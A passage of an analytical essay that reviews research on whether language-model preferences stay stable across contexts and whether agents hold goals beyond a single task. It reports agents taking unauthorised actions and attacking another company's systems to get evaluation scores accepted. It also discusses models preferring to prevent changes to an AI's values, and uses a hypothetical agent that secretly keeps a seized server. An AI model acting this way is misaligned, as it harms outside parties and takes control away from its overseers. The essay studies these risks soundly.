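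Neither side's argument settles the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether an agent will obey limits written into its instructions. If the agent gives its limits priority over the task, it won't take a server just because it rediscovers that one would be useful. If the limits count for only 50 hours' worth of success, the agent will break them for the billing project, where the server gains it 85 hours' worth. An agent can be unsafe in this way even if its task-specific goals are excellent.

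### Do fitted preferences stay the same?

The dialogue has no measurements of real models, but several groups have tried to measure what language models prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers drew the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, asked each question with the options in both orders, and counted how often the model chose each option.

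They then fitted a utility to every outcome. Their method treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If x has a mean of 1 and y a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. When one set of means and variances predicts most of a model's choices, the choices fit a single ranking with some noise.

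The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

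One of their results fits poorly with a single ranking over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and a larger sum months later, its answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which is steep for short delays and flatter for long ones. If the model applied the same curve afresh every day, it would abandon some of its plans without any new information, which is the problem Strotz described.

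Critics objected that the results don't show one utility function shared by all contexts. The questions describe outcomes as observations about the world, so a model may be judging what a piece of news implies. Suppose a model must choose between doctors saving a Nigerian from malaria and doctors saving an American. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so the first report is good news, but an American case might be a sign of an outbreak. A model that prefers the first report needn't value American lives less, and it might choose differently if it had to decide which patient to treat. In reply, the first author agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. He said that exchange rates between lives moved much closer to one for one when models could reason before answering. He still considers the utilities meaningful, but thinks they depend on how much a model can think.

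A forced choice can also create a preference where there was none. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated principles with their choices in detailed scenarios. It had to leave Claude out because Claude gave neutral answers when asked for its principles. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that always picks the first option as indifferent. But a model with incomplete preferences might also always pick the first option, and their questions weren't designed to distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference.

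Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the fitted utilities hold when the context changes. They gave five models the same choices between 50 outcomes, both as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

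A correlation of 0.96 is compatible with a lot of disagreement. Suppose 49 of the 50 outcomes fall into seven groups of seven, such as disasters at the bottom and cures for diseases at the top. If a change of context reversed the order within every group but kept the groups in order, the correlation would still be 0.96. Almost any system that understands the outcomes would rank nuclear war below a gift of $100, so agreement on the broad order is weak evidence that the model keeps the same goal from one task to the next.

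The relative values changed more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate differed by a factor of 2.47 between contexts, so an outcome that counted as twice as valuable as another in one context could count as nearly five times as valuable in a second. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other contexts.

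Changes of this size needn't stop an agent from finishing long tasks. In the earlier example of two 100-hour sessions devoted to goods A and B, if the relative value shifted by a factor of 2.47, the agent would lose only about 2% of each good. For a tenth of the pairs, the rates differed by a factor of 22 or more on average across the models, and a factor of 22 would mean a loss of about 16%. Some of those large factors probably mean little, since the ratio is unstable when one of the outcomes is nearly neutral.

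In these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least. If greater capability brought context-invariant goals, as Gillen claims, we would expect the reverse. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and none of them had a long task. Trhlik and colleagues also note that they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. A model writing a Reddit post may simply choose what seems to suit Reddit.

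Trhlik and colleagues note from earlier work that giving models a role to play also changes the values they express, but what a model says in a role is poor evidence of its own values. Their test avoids this problem by changing the model's task without giving it a role.

Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues with seven newer models and found that the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that hadn't been used in the fitting. It also found a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Choosing the better of two written outcomes is different from working harder to bring one about. The cross-task claim requires even more, because the agent must give up some success in one task to gain more in another.

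Agents that take their goals from people face a related problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, and the inconsistencies were large. These judgements are estimates of someone else's preferences, so they don't reveal the model's own. But they suggest that an agent with a fixed aim of serving its client could still weigh invoice features against records differently from one week to the next.

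### Agents that exceed their limits

Some agents have exceeded their limits in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running work took unauthorised actions while pursuing tasks people had assigned it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines OpenAI agents that went outside their evaluation and attacked another company's systems.

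These cases are good evidence that an agent can put its current task ahead of the limits on how it may do it. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while the long-running one often kept trying, much as Soares would have predicted. The cases also count against the idea that an AI will stay within its limits because it never thinks of crossing them. On this point, Gillen's expectations about the research project look better than MacDermott's.

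The agent may have broken some of the limits because it lost track of them, not because its goal outweighed them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep their behaviour acceptable for longer.

But pursuing a task beyond its limits doesn't by itself show that an agent has a goal that outlasts the task. In the attack on the other company, the agents were trying to get their results accepted by the program that scored the evaluation, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. One would expect this from agents with a strong goal for that task alone, but also from agents that want high scores in every task, a possibility Christiano raised. The agents also didn't all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation*, as posted on LessWrong, describes one that recognised the activity as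 malicious and decided not to take part.

Such cases can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the billing agent has a cross-task objective and a 90% chance that its objective ends with the project. Suppose also that either kind of agent would take over an extra server during the project in 90% of runs. Seeing the agent do so should leave the observer's estimate at 10%, because the takeover is equally likely under both explanations.

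The agent's behavior after delivery is more informative. Suppose the client has accepted the system, the agent can no longer affect that result, and its next task doesn't need the server. An agent with a cross-task objective might secretly keep the server in 80% of runs, while an agent with only a task-long objective might do so in 10%, out of habit or neglect. If the agent keeps it, the observer's estimate of the probability that it has a cross-task objective should rise from 10% to about 47%. The estimate should rise further if the agent then does worse on the payroll project to keep the server running, particularly if agents with quite different first projects do the same.
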